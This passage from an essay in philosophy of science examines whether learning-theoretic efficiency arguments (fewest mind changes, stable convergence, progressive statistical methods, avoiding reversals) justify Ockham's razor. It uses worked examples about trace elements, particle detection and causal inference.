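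Bazhenov and colleagues also determine when the learner needs no changes of mind. Every structure on the list must have some finite feature that no other structure on it shares. For example, suppose one graph contains a triangle, the other contains a loop of four points, and all their other points are isolated. The learner can wait to answer until she sees one of these shapes. This agrees with Schulte's condition that the evidence must eventually settle the question.

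*A Rank for Discontinuities of Multivalued Functions* (2026) extends the theory to problems with more than one acceptable answer. It proves a counterpart of Luo and Schulte's result that a low enough rank guarantees success within a given number of changes. It also notes that a solver allowed *k* changes has *k* + 1 attempts, and that an opponent in the corresponding game can make the solver abandon only *k* of them.

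Zhou Lu's *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference*, from September 2026, examines when a learner can be sure of making only finitely many errors, with no limit set in advance. Lu considers predictions instead of theories. A fixed but unknown rule assigns 0 or 1 to each input. In each round, the learner sees an input, predicts its label and then learns the correct one. She succeeds if she makes finitely many errors on every sequence of inputs, whichever possible rule is the true one.

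Lu's guarantee is weak because the number of errors may depend on both the rule and the order of the inputs. A stronger guarantee would set a maximum for each rule that holds whatever the order of the inputs, and a still stronger one would set a single maximum for all rules and all sequences.

Lu proves that such a learner exists exactly when we can order all possible finite records of labelled inputs in a way that meets two conditions. Given a record, the learner selects the part that comes earliest in that order and bases her predictions on it. The first condition is that records that disagree about some label must lead her to select different parts, so that the selected part always determines a consistent set of predictions. The second is that, among the records that fit any one rule, it must be impossible to keep moving to earlier ones forever. Each error makes her select an earlier part,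 so the second condition ensures that the errors eventually stop.

One of Lu's examples is close to effect accounting. The possible rules assign 1 to finitely many inputs and 0 to all the others. The learner predicts 1 for inputs she has already seen labelled 1, and 0 for the rest. Each error reveals another input with label 1, so she makes at most as many errors as there are such inputs. Lu counts wrong predictions, which are much rarer than false answers. If zinc matters, Ruth may falsely say "none" for 30 million reports. But if she predicts before each report that it will contain no new effect, she is wrong only when the effect of zinc appears.

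Lu's proof shows why the theorem doesn't by itself support Ockham's razor. Lu takes any learner who is sure to make only finitely many errors and constructs a suitable order from the records of those errors. The learner could be someone like Tom, who predicts 1 for a favourite input until shown that its label is 0. This hunch may add an error, but the total is still finite, so the construction still yields an order that meets both conditions.

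## Does the advantage survive when probabilities are brought in?

The efficiency theorem ranks methods by their worst cases and uses no probabilities. The advantage of starting with the simpler hypothesis can disappear if an inquirer averages over possible worlds, weighting them by how likely she thinks an effect is, but it survives if she only randomises her answers. For noisy measurements, Kelly and others have had to rebuild the argument, and they have only partly done so.

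### Averaging over possible worlds

Schulte's physicist says "no particle" until an experiment detects one. Suppose a colleague says "the particle exists" until experiment *i*, switches to "no particle" if none has been detected by then, and switches back if one is detected later. Kelly compares their expected numbers of mind changes, which are averages over the possible worlds, weighted by probability. Let *a* be the probability that there is no particle, *b* the probability that the first detection comes by experiment *i*, and *c* the probability that it comes later.

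The physicist changes her mind once if there is ever a detection, so she expects *b* + *c* changes. Her colleague changes his mind once if there is no particle, twice if it appears late, and never if it appears in time, so he expects *a* + 2*c*. She does better exactly when

*b* + *c* < *a* + 2*c*.

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, this is the same as *b* < 1/2.

If *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.1, the physicist expects 0.7 changes of mind and her colleague expects 0.5, so his bet does better. If *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.1, she expects 0.4 and he expects 0.8, so the bet does worse.

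The result also depends on how long he is prepared to hold out. In the table, the probability that there is no particle is always 0.3.

| He gives up after | *b* | *c* | She expects | He expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 experiments | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 experiments | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 experiments | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.32 |

If "no particle" has a probability below one half, a stubborn enough bettor always beats the physicist, and more stubbornness helps him further. To beat every such bettor, she has to give it at least one half, which makes it at least as probable as all the possible dates of a first detection put together. Kelly objects that choosing such a probability assumes the preference for simplicity that the argument was supposed to justify. He concludes that Bayesians, who represent their opinions as probabilities and update them on the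 evidence, must either beg the question or come down strongly against Ockham's razor.

I think this overstates the case against the razor, because Kelly compares the bettor only with someone who answers from the start. The physicist could instead say nothing until experiment *i* and then follow the natural method. She would change her mind only if the particle turned up after that, so she would expect *c* changes, or 0.1 in the first example. The bettor expects more than that unless the particle is certain to appear by experiment *i*, in which case neither expects any. The physicist's policy is also a simple-first method, so counting expected mind changes doesn't favour complex guesses over simple-first methods in general. But it does favour staying silent indefinitely, since waiting for one more experiment can only lower *c*. A Bayesian who wants an answer today must also weigh delay and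 false answers, and whether she should bet on the particle depends on her probabilities.

Kelly takes the result as a further reason to compare worst cases within each complexity class, which requires no probabilities. This is a good reason for an inquirer who has no evidence about how often such effects exist or how soon they appear. If she knew that experimenters had found 60 of the last 100 predicted particles within 1,000 experiments, she would have some reason to compare averages instead.

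A Bayesian may also reach a version of Ockham's razor by requiring convergence to the truth. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, describes a condition that the statistician David Freedman proposed in 1963. It requires initial probabilities such that, whichever hypothesis is true, an inquirer who updates them on growing evidence has a high chance of becoming nearly certain of that hypothesis. According to Lin, this condition restricts the initial probabilities more than one might expect, and in some curve-fitting problems it implies a form of the razor.

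### Letting a coin decide

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock can lose every round. If she chooses each option with probability one third, no opponent can make her lose more than a third of the time on average. Randomising therefore improves her worst case. Kelly's argument also relies on worst cases, but Kelly and Mayo-Wilson proved in 2010 that an inquirer who randomises can't do better than Ruth.

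They count mind changes in two ways. One is the expected number of times an inquirer drops an answer. The other is the number of mind changes *in chance*, which is the sum of all the drops in the probability of giving each answer. If the chance that she says "none" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 between two reports, that adds 0.7 to the total. In symbols, the total is

Σ max(0, *P*ₙ₋₁(*A*) − *P*ₙ(*A*)),

where *P*ₙ(*A*) is the chance that she gives answer *A* after *n* reports, and the sum runs over all answers and all reports. For someone who never randomises, every chance is 0 or 1 and the total is the ordinary count. A randomised method converges if, in every world, the chance of giving the true answer approaches 1.

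The forcing argument still works when the inquirer randomises. Suppose the reports bring nothing new until her chance of saying "none" is above 0.99. The effect of zinc then appears, and nothing else does until her chance of saying {*a*} is above 0.99. By then her chance of saying "none" has fallen by more than 0.98. If boron's effect now appears, her chance of saying {*a*} falls by more than 0.98 in the same way, for a total of more than 1.96 mind changes in chance. We could replace 0.99 with any number closer to 1, so her worst case with two effects is at least two mind changes, like Ruth's.

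An inquirer can't keep randomising her answers forever, as a rock-paper-scissors player can, because convergence requires her to become almost certain to give the true answer. If the next effect appears late enough, her answers will hardly be random by then.

Randomising can also do harm. If Tom tosses a coin to decide whether to open with {*a*} or "none", he can expect up to 2.5 mind changes in a world with two effects, halfway between Ruth's two and the three he risks if he is sure to open with {*a*}. An inquirer who tosses a fair coin at each report to choose between "none" and silence does much worse. She has a one in four chance of saying "none" at one report and dropping it at the next, so over 100 empty reports she can expect about 25 mind changes, while Ruth would not change her mind at all.

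Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's theorem extends the earlier equivalence to randomised methods, for questions without short skeptical paths. If the timing of mind changes counts, a convergent method is efficient from now on exactly when it is certain to obey Ockham's razor and to be stalwart. This holds for both expected mind changes and mind changes in chance, even if false answers also count. If timing doesn't count, the equivalence holds only for methods judged from the start of inquiry, and it needs extra assumptions, as it does for methods that don't randomise.

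The theorem allows the inquirer, but not nature, to randomise. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson suggest that if nature randomised too, we could interpret its probabilities as the scientist's own prior probabilities over worlds. Their result uses no such probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the advantage holds for a bettor who has them.

### Noisy measurements

Until now, Ruth's trials have never given a false positive. In a real field trial, the weather and soil also affect the yield. Suppose we compare pairs of plots, one with added zinc and one without. The differences in yield are normally distributed with an unknown mean *μ* and a standard deviation of 1. The agronomists want to know whether *μ* is exactly zero. Any set of measurements is possible whatever *μ* is, so the data never strictly refute either answer.

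A standard statistical test rejects "zero" if the average of the measurements is too far from zero. Its significance level is the largest chance of rejecting "zero" when "zero" is true, and researchers often set this at 5%. But if Ruth uses 5% at every sample size and zinc has no effect, her chance of giving the right answer stays at 95% however many plots she measures, so her method doesn't converge. She has to lower the significance level towards zero as the sample grows, though not so quickly that the test keeps missing small effects.

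One rule that works is to reject "zero" when the average of *N* measurements is more than 1/*N*^(1/4) from zero. This cut-off is about 0.32 for 100 measurements and 0.1 for 10,000. False rejections become ever rarer because the cut-off shrinks more slowly than the typical sampling error, 1/√*N*. Any real effect is still detected eventually, because the cut-off shrinks towards zero. The table gives the chance that Ruth answers "zero" under this rule.

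| True mean | 100 measurements | 10,000 measurements | 1,000,000 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 88% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Many other schedules also converge. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson suggest, but do not prove, that the aim of avoiding mind changes could limit how fast the significance level may fall.

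The last row of the table is an example of forcing with noisy data. With 10,000 measurements, this test still can't distinguish a mean of 0.05 from zero, but with a million it can. The same can happen with any convergent method. If zinc has no effect, there is some sample size at which the method has a chance above 99% of giving "zero". If zinc has a small enough effect, samples of that size look almost exactly as they would with no effect, so the chance of "zero" is still above 99%. But because the method is convergent, its chance of giving "not zero" must be above 99% at some larger sample size. The chance of "zero" therefore falls by more than 0.98, which is almost a full mind change in chance.

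Now suppose Tom uses a method that starts with a 95% chance of answering "not zero" even when the mean is zero. If the mean is zero or close to it, he must eventually become almost certain to answer "zero". This adds about 0.95 to his total. If the mean is tiny but not zero, he must then go back to "not zero", which adds almost one more.

Counting mind changes in chance is useful here because it leaves out much of the noise. Near the point where a test begins to detect an effect, its answer may alternate as new measurements come in because the average keeps crossing the cut-off. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson suspect that the expected number of mind changes may have no upper limit even for simple tests, since for some values of *μ* the chance of "zero" stays near one half over many sample sizes. A chance that barely moves adds little to the number of mind changes in chance.

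In 2010 these arguments didn't yet amount to an efficiency theorem for statistics. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson still had to prove that methods which prefer simple hypotheses come close to the lowest possible worst case, that other methods don't, and that both results hold when a question can require several mind changes. They expected only the first of these proofs to be straightforward, and only for questions like the one about the mean. With noisy data, a convergent method will sometimes give an answer that is too complex, so it can obey the razor only approximately.

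### Causal conclusions that reverse

Mind changes in chance matter in practice when researchers infer causes without experiments. A causal network consists of variables with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A correlation between *X* and *Y* doesn't show which causes the other, but a third variable may help. Suppose *Z* is correlated with *Y* but not with *X*. If *Y* caused *X*, we would expect *Z* to be correlated with *X* too. So, leaving aside hidden common causes, a researcher may conclude that *X* and *Z* are separate causes of *Y*.

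This conclusion relies on *Z* and *X* being uncorrelated, and a larger sample may reveal a correlation. Perhaps *Y* really causes *X*, and *Z* influences *X* both directly and through *Y*, with opposite effects that almost cancel. Once the researcher detects the small correlation that remains, she no longer has a reason to conclude that *X* causes *Y*. She may then find a fourth variable that is weakly correlated with *X* and uncorrelated with *Y*, and the same reasoning suggests that *Y* causes *X*.

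The correlation between *X* and *Y* may have been strong throughout. In a randomised experiment, an effect that goes undetected in a large sample is usually too small to matter. But in this example, a tiny correlation elsewhere in the network determines whether changing *X* would have a large effect on *Y* or none.

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2010), in *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification*, prove that no convergent method can rule out such reversals in two standard families of networks, linear networks with normally distributed noise and networks whose variables have finitely many possible values. If *k* other variables so far have no connection to anything in the network, every convergent method makes at least *k* mind changes in chance about the arrow between *X* and *Y* in the worst case. Researchers can nearly always think of more variables to measure, so in practice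 the number of reversals has no obvious limit. The result also applies to Bayesian methods, because a Bayesian can choose initial probabilities that make the reversals unlikely but not impossible.

For some other families of networks, researchers have found methods that identify the direction of an arrow without risking a reversal. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson point out that these methods avoid reversals by drawing no causal conclusions until the data depart noticeably from the linear, normally distributed case.

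They also ran simulations with four published procedures for causal inference. They built a network in which *X* causes *Y* and chose the strengths of the other connections so that growing samples would first suggest the true arrow, then the reverse, and then the true one again. At each sample size they generated 100 samples and recorded how often each procedure inferred each arrow. The lowest possible total for this sequence is about two mind changes in chance.

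The procedures differ in how they treat patterns of correlation:

- PC tests whether variables are independent once others are held fixed, and saves time by deducing some independencies from others.
- CPC, a more conservative version, cross-checks these deductions.
- GES compares whole networks by a score that rewards fit and penalises extra arrows.

The fourth procedure, FCI, is related to PC and behaved much like it.

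CPC and GES came close to the minimum of two changes. In the original network, GES gave up the true arrow but was slow to adopt the reversed one, and did so fully only after Kelly and Mayo-Wilson adjusted three of the connections. PC and FCI made an additional partial change, as their chance of giving the true arrow rose briefly near a sample size of 10,000 and then fell again. At that size, PC's tests missed a weak dependence about a third of the time, and in those cases it inferred that *X* causes *Y*, although the reverse arrow was equally simple and compatible with the data. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson count this as a breach of Ockham's razor, which requires an inquirer to wait when the simplest answers tie.

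PC's premature answer happened to be true, so someone with 10,000 observations from this network would have been right more often with PC than with CPC. The simulation therefore illustrates the drawback of making a guess that later has to be withdrawn, but it does not show a higher error rate at that sample size. One network built to produce reversals also cannot establish how common they are in practice or which procedure is best overall.

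### Methods whose chance of being right hardly falls

In these simulations, the procedures moved away from the true arrow as data accumulated, then returned to it. Genin's later work focuses on limiting this kind of loss. It also responds to Sober, who doubted in 2015 that Schulte and Kelly's argument applies to theories that are only probabilistically related to the data.

Genin and Kelly, in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (2017), extend the idea of proving a hypothesis from observations to statistics. Roughly, a hypothesis is statistically verifiable if, for any error limit you choose, some method keeps the chance of wrongly asserting the hypothesis below that limit at every sample size, and is almost certain to assert the hypothesis as the sample grows if it is true. "The mean is not zero" is verifiable in this sense, but "the mean is zero" isn't, because a mean very close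 to zero could always produce similar samples. Genin and Kelly prove that the statistically verifiable hypotheses are the open sets of a topology, just as verifiable hypotheses are when the data contain no noise. They can therefore reuse their earlier definition of simplicity, on which "zero" is simpler than "not zero" for the same reason that "no particle" is simpler than "the particle exists".

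Genin (2018), in *The Topology of Statistical Inquiry*, calls a convergent method *progressive* if its chance of giving the true answer always rises as the sample grows, whichever answer is true. Standard methods are often not progressive. In a hypothetical example from Genin's *Dissertation Abstract*, researchers test a migraine drug on 100 patients, with a better than 50% chance of detecting a benefit if there is one. Others propose to repeat the study with 150 patients, but their chance of detecting the benefit is only 40%.

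This can happen in simple tests. Suppose we test whether a coin favours heads and allow at most a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it does. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, our chance of detecting the bias is as follows.

| Tosses | Heads needed | Chance of detecting the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 59% |
| 6 | 6 | 53% |
| 7 | 7 | 48% |
| 8 | 7 | 81% |

With six or seven tosses, allowing even one tail would raise the chance of a false alarm above 5%, so the test must require every toss to land heads, which is harder to meet with each added toss. With eight, the test can allow one tail. The chance of detection therefore falls at six tosses and again at seven, then jumps at eight. Genin cites a 2002 paper in which Chernick and Liu found this behaviour in standard tests of proportions.

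Perfect progress is impossible for some questions, including whether a mean is zero. If the mean is zero, a method that converges to the truth must become less likely to answer "not zero" as the sample grows. Samples look almost the same when the mean is tiny but not zero, so the method must also become less likely to answer "not zero" in that case for a while, even though that answer is right.

Genin therefore sets a weaker standard. A convergent method is α-progressive if, whichever answer is true, its chance of giving that answer never falls by more than α between any sample size and any larger one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states this limit only for one additional observation at a time, which would allow many small falls to add up to a large one.

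Genin proves that for typical problems there is an α-progressive method for every α above zero. He also proves that every α-progressive method must obey a probabilistic version of Ockham's razor. The question about the mean illustrates why. Suppose α is 5%, but Tom's method has a 20% chance of giving "not zero" at some sample size when the mean is zero. If the mean is instead tiny, he still has about a 20% chance of giving "not zero", which is now the right answer. Because his method must converge to "zero" when the mean is zero, that chance falls almost to zero at larger samples that are still too small to reveal the effect. His chance of being right therefore falls by nearly 20 percentage points, which is more than α allows. To avoid this, he must never have more than a 5% chance of giving the complex answer when the simple one is true.

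For this question, the probabilistic razor amounts to a limit on the significance level. The argument does not depend on a prior probability that the mean is zero, but it does assume that Tom minds a fall in his chance of being right even in worlds where the effect is tiny.

The choice of question matters here as well. If a researcher asks only about the arrow between *X* and *Y*, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's theorem rules out a small α for the families of networks they studied, because a convergent method can be nearly certain to give the true arrow and later nearly certain to give the reverse. Genin constructs α-progressive methods for a different question, which asks for the true network's Markov equivalence class, the set of networks that imply the same pattern of independence as the true one. A researcher who gives the right arrow as part of a wrong network hasn't yet found the true answer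 to this question, so she doesn't lose it when she drops that network.

Genin's theorem limits how far the chance of a true answer can fall. It doesn't establish that simple-first methods have the lowest total of mind changes in chance in every complexity class, so it doesn't complete the project that Kelly and Mayo-Wilson outlined in 2010. Obeying the razor also isn't enough to make a method α-progressive. A test could keep false alarms rare and still lose most of its power at certain sample sizes, for example if it ignored the data at every multiple of 100 up to some maximum.

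The June 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia presents Genin's result as the statistical counterpart of the earlier theorems about Ockham's razor. In 2020, Genin and Mayo-Wilson studied which causal questions are statistically decidable in linear networks with non-normal noise, and in 2021 Genin studied the same problem for networks with hidden common causes. *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements* (Boeken, Skapinakis, Genin and Mooij, 2026) extends the topological approach to inexact measurements.

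## Why should a truth-seeker want fewer changes of mind?

In the trace-element example, Ruth and Tom reached the truth at the same report and gave the same number of false answers, but Tom changed his mind three times and Ruth twice. Someone who cares only about the truth may wonder what Ruth gained. Fewer reversals mean fewer reprints and less embarrassment, but Kelly thinks they also matter to a truth-seeker.

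### Epistemic or merely convenient?

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson argue that a method is justified mainly by its connection with the truth, and that a method with needless reversals has a weaker connection than one that takes the most direct route. They compare the inquirer to a fighter pilot, who may have to zigzag to follow a target but can expect a reprimand for needless loops. Kelly had already argued in 2007 that if epistemology differs from the psychology of belief in its concern with reaching the truth, then avoiding reversals is a more clearly epistemic aim than coherence or plausibility.

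Fitzpatrick finds it natural to see the number of mind changes as a purely practical matter, but he warns critics not to assume this without argument. Many epistemologists call a value epistemic if pursuing it helps people form true beliefs. Ease of understanding does not meet this standard, but on Kelly's view efficient convergence does, because it leads to true beliefs quickly and stably.

"Quickly" is too strong, since a simple-first inquirer may wait as long as she likes before answering. A loop would also delay a pilot, but Tom's loop didn't delay him. So Kelly's argument must depend on stability, or on something bad about the reversals themselves.

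In his 2005 draft, Kelly appeals to scientific practice. Scientists disapprove of retracted articles, and he thinks they are right to, because nobody can compare a colleague's theory directly with the truth, whereas a retraction is a visible sign that something went wrong. But scientists mostly object to retractions that reveal carelessness or fraud. They don't normally blame a laboratory that reports no effect in good faith and finds one later with better equipment.

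Kelly also offers a short proof by induction. Whether a claim is verifiable clearly matters to epistemology, and if it is verifiable, an inquirer needs at most one mind change, as in the particle problem. Being one mind change away from an epistemically relevant state is therefore relevant too. Being two changes away is then also relevant, because it is one change away from being one change away, and the same reasoning extends to any number of changes.

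This is a good reason to classify questions by how many mind changes they require, as Putnam did, but a weaker reason to think Tom does worse as a truth-seeker by risking three changes on a question that requires only two. The proof also assumes that importance carries over in full from each step to the next.

### Progress and dogmatism

Some people regard changes of mind as a healthy sign of progress. Kelly welcomes the admission that science can't avoid them, but replies that this excuses only the necessary ones. Both of Ruth's changes followed the discovery of a new effect, whereas Tom's first followed 20 reports in which nothing had happened.

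The opposite worry is that an inquirer who dislikes changing her mind will cling to her theories. Schulte cites Thomas Kuhn's observation that scientists may keep a troubled paradigm because retraining and re-equipping everyone is expensive. He illustrates the worry with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's hypothesis that some computer program can match human intelligence. Researchers might believe this while every program they try fails. If they reasoned like the physicist who always waits for one more experiment, they would always try one more program and never give up, even if no program could succeed.

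People who already hold a complex answer can't keep it forever if it keeps failing and they are to converge to the truth, but this requirement doesn't determine after which failure they should give it up. Counting only the worst-case number of mind changes gives them no reason to do so sooner, which is why Kelly also considers when the changes happen. The charge of dogmatism is therefore fair against the bare count, at least for these people.

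Ruth can stick stubbornly to "none", the simplest answer, much more safely than Tom can stick to {*a*}, because an effect will eventually refute "none" if it is false. Tom may have to give up {*a*} without ever being proved wrong.

### Beliefs that true evidence could dislodge

Plato asked in the *Meno* why knowledge is worth more than true belief. *Knowledge, Despite Evidence to the Contrary* recounts his answer that knowledge is more stable. A traveller who knows the way to Larissa is less likely to take a wrong turn than one who only has a true belief about it, because an explanation ties the known truth to the traveller's mind.

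Kelly and Mayo-Wilson similarly claim that a true belief isn't knowledge if true information alone could make the believer drop it. On their view, Tom's early true belief wasn't knowledge, because 20 empty reports are enough to make him abandon it, so Ruth was not behind him in knowledge. This gives them a reply to the objection that Tom is ahead of Ruth if only zinc matters, since he is right from the first report and she is wrong until zinc's effect appears.

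They need only this negative claim. It would be much less plausible to claim that every true belief that survives all further true evidence is knowledge. In a world without effects, Ruth's answer of "none" would survive all such evidence, but she hardly knows it is true after a single report.

Even the negative claim is open to doubt, because true information can mislead. Suppose zinc's effect has appeared, and the laboratory then sends Ruth a letter that withdraws the finding by mistake. It is true that the laboratory sent the letter, and she might reasonably suspend judgement on reading it, but she could still have known about zinc's effect the day before. Tom's empty reports mislead him in a similar way, since they suggest that zinc doesn't matter when it does. One could say that he lacked knowledge because he was guessing, whether or not he would have given up the guess.

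The argument also doesn't fully justify Kelly's count of mind changes, because it applies only to dropping a true answer. In the world where zinc and boron both matter, every answer Tom drops is false, so the argument doesn't count against his extra reversal there.

### Never losing the truth

Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, bases a rival standard on this distinction. He objects that Putnam, Schulte and Kelly count every dropped answer against an inquirer, although dropping a falsehood is good. He calls convergence *stable* if an inquirer who gives the true answer keeps it from then on. Genin's progressive methods are a statistical version of the same idea.

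Ruth's method is stable because she drops an answer only when an effect has refuted it. Tom's method isn't stable, because he gives up the true answer if only zinc matters and its effect is slow to appear. So Lin's standard counts against Tom's hunch only because of worlds in which the hunch is correct.

Lin developed the standard for a question on which no method can meet Kelly's basic requirement. He asks whether all ravens are black, without assuming that a white raven would eventually be observed if one existed. If a demon always hid the white ravens, a world with one could produce exactly the same observations as a world without any, so no method converges to the truth in both.

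Lin proposes aiming for the best possible kind of convergence, graded by where and how it happens. Converging everywhere would be best. If that is impossible, an inquirer can try to converge *almost everywhere*, which means that under each hypothesis the exceptions are negligible in a topological sense. Whatever she has seen so far, further evidence compatible with the hypothesis could rule out all the exceptions at once. For example, if some ravens are white, a white one could always appear next, which would rule out every world where they stay hidden. She can also try to converge on a *maximal domain*, which means that no other method converges in all the same worlds and more.

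The best way to converge is without ever giving a false answer, and the next best is stably. In the raven problem, nobody can avoid every false answer and also converge almost everywhere. The best attainable combination is stable convergence almost everywhere and on a maximal domain. Lin proves that anyone who achieves this combination never denies that all ravens are black before seeing a counterexample, and eventually affirms that they are all black if no counterexample appears.

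Stability is essential to this result. Suppose an inquirer says "not all ravens are black" while she has observed only black ravens. Once she sees something else, such as a shoe, she says "all are black" until a white raven appears. Among the worlds where all ravens are black, she fails only in the one where she observes only black ravens forever, so she too converges almost everywhere. But if a white raven appears after the shoe, her first answer was true and she dropped it when she saw the shoe.

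Lin warns against concluding that we may ignore whatever is topologically negligible, because every single world is negligible by itself. The topology also does not make hidden ravens improbable. His argument depends on the further premise that higher grades of convergence are better ideals, and a skeptic about ravens can reject that premise.

The connection with simplicity is more general. Lin calls one hypothesis simpler than another if all the evidence compatible with the first is also compatible with the second, but not vice versa. He proves that a method which converges almost everywhere is stable exactly when anyone following it never gives an answer while a simpler one fits the evidence, and always keeps an answer until the evidence refutes it.

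The second condition explains the first. An inquirer who keeps each answer until it is refuted never drops a true one, since evidence can't refute a true answer. But this policy works only if she starts with a simple answer. If Tom kept {*a*} until something refuted it, he would keep it forever in a world without effects, where it is false.

Lin extends part of the result to degrees of belief. Suppose that once someone's probability for the true hypothesis exceeds one half, further evidence never lowers it and eventually brings it close to certainty. If she also converges almost everywhere, she can't give a hypothesis a probability above one half while a simpler hypothesis fits the evidence.

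### Needless reversals and returns

Genin and Kelly keep closer to the idea of a direct route. They want an inquirer to avoid cycles, the returns to a rejected answer described earlier, and also needless *reversals*, in which she replaces an answer with one that contradicts it. Suspending judgement is not a reversal. They also let her give partial answers, such as "zinc or boron matters, but not both".

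They connect these ideas with belief revision theory, which studies how people should revise their beliefs given new information. Its guiding idea, from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, is to add or drop a belief only when new information requires it. Applied strictly, this would forbid someone who starts by suspending judgement from ever generalising, because "all ravens are black" never follows from what she has seen. It would also forbid her from dropping a belief that the evidence hasn't refuted.

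Genin and Kelly agree with those who find these rules too strict for inductive inference, and adopt a weaker rule called "no reversal without refutation". An inquirer may suspend judgement or narrow her answer at any time, but may switch to a contrary answer only if the evidence has refuted the old one. They prove that a convergent inquirer who never gives a refuted answer avoids cycles if and only if she follows this rule.

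If Tom switches from {*a*} to "none" before anything has refuted {*a*}, then {*a*} may still be true, in which case he would have to return to it. Conversely, if someone leaves an answer for a contrary one and later returns to it while it is still compatible with the evidence, then nothing had refuted it when she left, so she broke the rule.

Avoiding cycles requires Ockham's razor, so a modest rule about changing beliefs leads to a rule about which beliefs to adopt. The razor alone doesn't prevent cycles, because someone could follow it and still switch back and forth between two equally simple answers.

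Avoiding needless reversals is a different aim. Genin and Kelly call a method reversal-optimal if evidence could force any convergent inquirer to make every reversal the method involves. Where such methods exist, they are exactly the *patient* methods, which never lead anyone to rule out a simplest answer that fits the evidence.

An inquirer can achieve either aim without the other. Suppose a colleague of Ruth's begins with "either zinc and boron both matter or neither does". This is patient, because it leaves "none" open. If zinc's effect appears and boron's is slow to follow, she must switch to {*a*}, and later to {*a*, *b*}. She reverses twice, as Ruth does, but her last answer implies "both or neither" again, which she had rejected, so she has gone through a cycle. Someone who knows that exactly one of the two elements matters, and guesses boron until zinc's effect appears, risks no cycle,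 but if that effect does appear, he must make a reversal that he could have avoided by waiting.

### How soon the truth arrives

None of these standards requires an inquirer to answer promptly, which is one reason to take seriously Shalizi's doubts in *Occam's Razor* about what "faster" means in Kelly's theorems. Schulte's time efficiency, the speed test introduced earlier, is closer to the everyday meaning, because a method fails it if a rival is sometimes faster and never slower.

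Schulte proves that a convergent method passes exactly when the inquirer always takes her current answer seriously. This means that, at every stage, the evidence is compatible with some world where she has already settled on the truth. If there were no such world at some stage, she could pick any world still possible, adopt its true answer now and keep that answer in that world. She would then settle earlier in that world and no later in any other. If there always is such a world, a rival who settles earlier somewhere must disagree with her at some stage, and he then settles later in a world where she had already settled on the truth.

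As the particle problem showed, this standard rules out waiting but not a complex first answer, and only the natural method both meets it and minimises mind changes. Schulte proves the same for Goodman's riddle with infinitely many switching dates. Someone who predicts that emeralds will turn blue in 2050 can meet the standard, but only someone who says "all emeralds are green" until a blue one appears also minimises mind changes.

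The two aims can conflict, as in the version of the riddle with a single possible switching date, where the way to avoid all mind changes is to wait. Even when an inquirer can meet both aims, they don't always require the simplest answer. Ruth's guess of {*a*, *b*, *c*}, made with a change to spare, meets both if we judge only her overall worst case.

### Where the standards agree

The table compares the standards for inquirers who either give a complete answer or suspend judgement. Its entries for needless reversals apply where a reversal-optimal method exists.

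| Standard | Forbids an answer more complex than the evidence requires? | Forbids dropping the simplest answer to suspend judgement? | Requires waiting when the simplest answers tie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest mind changes in every complexity class | yes | yes | yes |
| Stable convergence | yes | yes | no |
| No return to a rejected answer | yes | no | no |
| No needless reversals | yes | no | yes |
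| Time efficiency | no | yes | no, it forbids waiting |

The rule against premature complexity therefore doesn't depend on counting mind changes. Someone who agrees with Lin that dropping a falsehood is no loss still has a reason to follow the rule. Stalwartness and waiting have less support, because each follows from only some of these standards.

The case for "all green" in Goodman's riddle depends more heavily on counting changes of mind. The other standards that favour simplicity support "all green" if the question is only whether all emeralds are green, but not if each switching date is a separate answer. In that case "all green" isn't simpler than "blue from 2050 on" in Lin's sense or in Genin and Kelly's. Someone who predicts the switch, and turns to "all green" when 2050 passes without one, never drops a true answer or returns to a rejected one. No method is reversal-optimal here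 either, because a more cautious person could always have waited to see the emerald that refutes "all green". The objection to predicting the switch is that it risks a second change of mind.

### Wanting the truth soon in ordinary conditions

An inquirer who wants to be right soon, and who doesn't expect effects to appear at the most awkward moments, may find this argument irrelevant. In the earlier example, the probability of a detection within 1,000 experiments was 60%. Someone who bets on the particle for that long therefore has a 60% chance of being right from the first day and staying right. Schulte's physicist, who starts with "no particle", has only a 30% chance.

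Judging methods by stability or cycles instead of mind changes doesn't answer her, because those standards also rule out a method for what could happen in *some* possible world, however unusual. Time efficiency is less pessimistic, but it allows both the bet and the simple answer. She has a good reason to bet if the evidence supports her probabilities well.

Some people think that a preference for short descriptions would serve a truth-seeker better. If physicists had found 254 kinds of particle, and a short formula implied 256, they might reach the truth sooner by trusting the formula. This would help if nature tends to follow short formulas, but Kelly wants to avoid assumptions of that kind. He also objects that the length of a description depends on the programming language used to write it. Translating between two languages changes lengths by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount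 can be large enough to reverse any ranking you choose.

The periodic table is a harder case for Kelly. Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in it for undiscovered elements, and chemists soon found gallium, which filled one of them. A chemist who said that there were no more elements to find would have taken longer to reach the truth. Kelly can allow for such patterns if they belong to the background knowledge and rule out some sets of elements, because the simplest remaining answer may then include elements that nobody has seen. But his worst-case comparison ignores a pattern that only makes further elements likely, and an inquirer who wants the truth soon would be unwise to ignore it.

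## Does efficiency give a reason to believe the simpler hypothesis?

Suppose a farmer reads in Ruth's latest bulletin that no trace element affects wheat yield, and has to decide whether to buy zinc this spring. He may accept that Ruth's method has the best worst case in every complexity class, and that a truth-seeker should want fewer changes of mind. But he still wants to know how sure he can be that zinc won't affect his yield.

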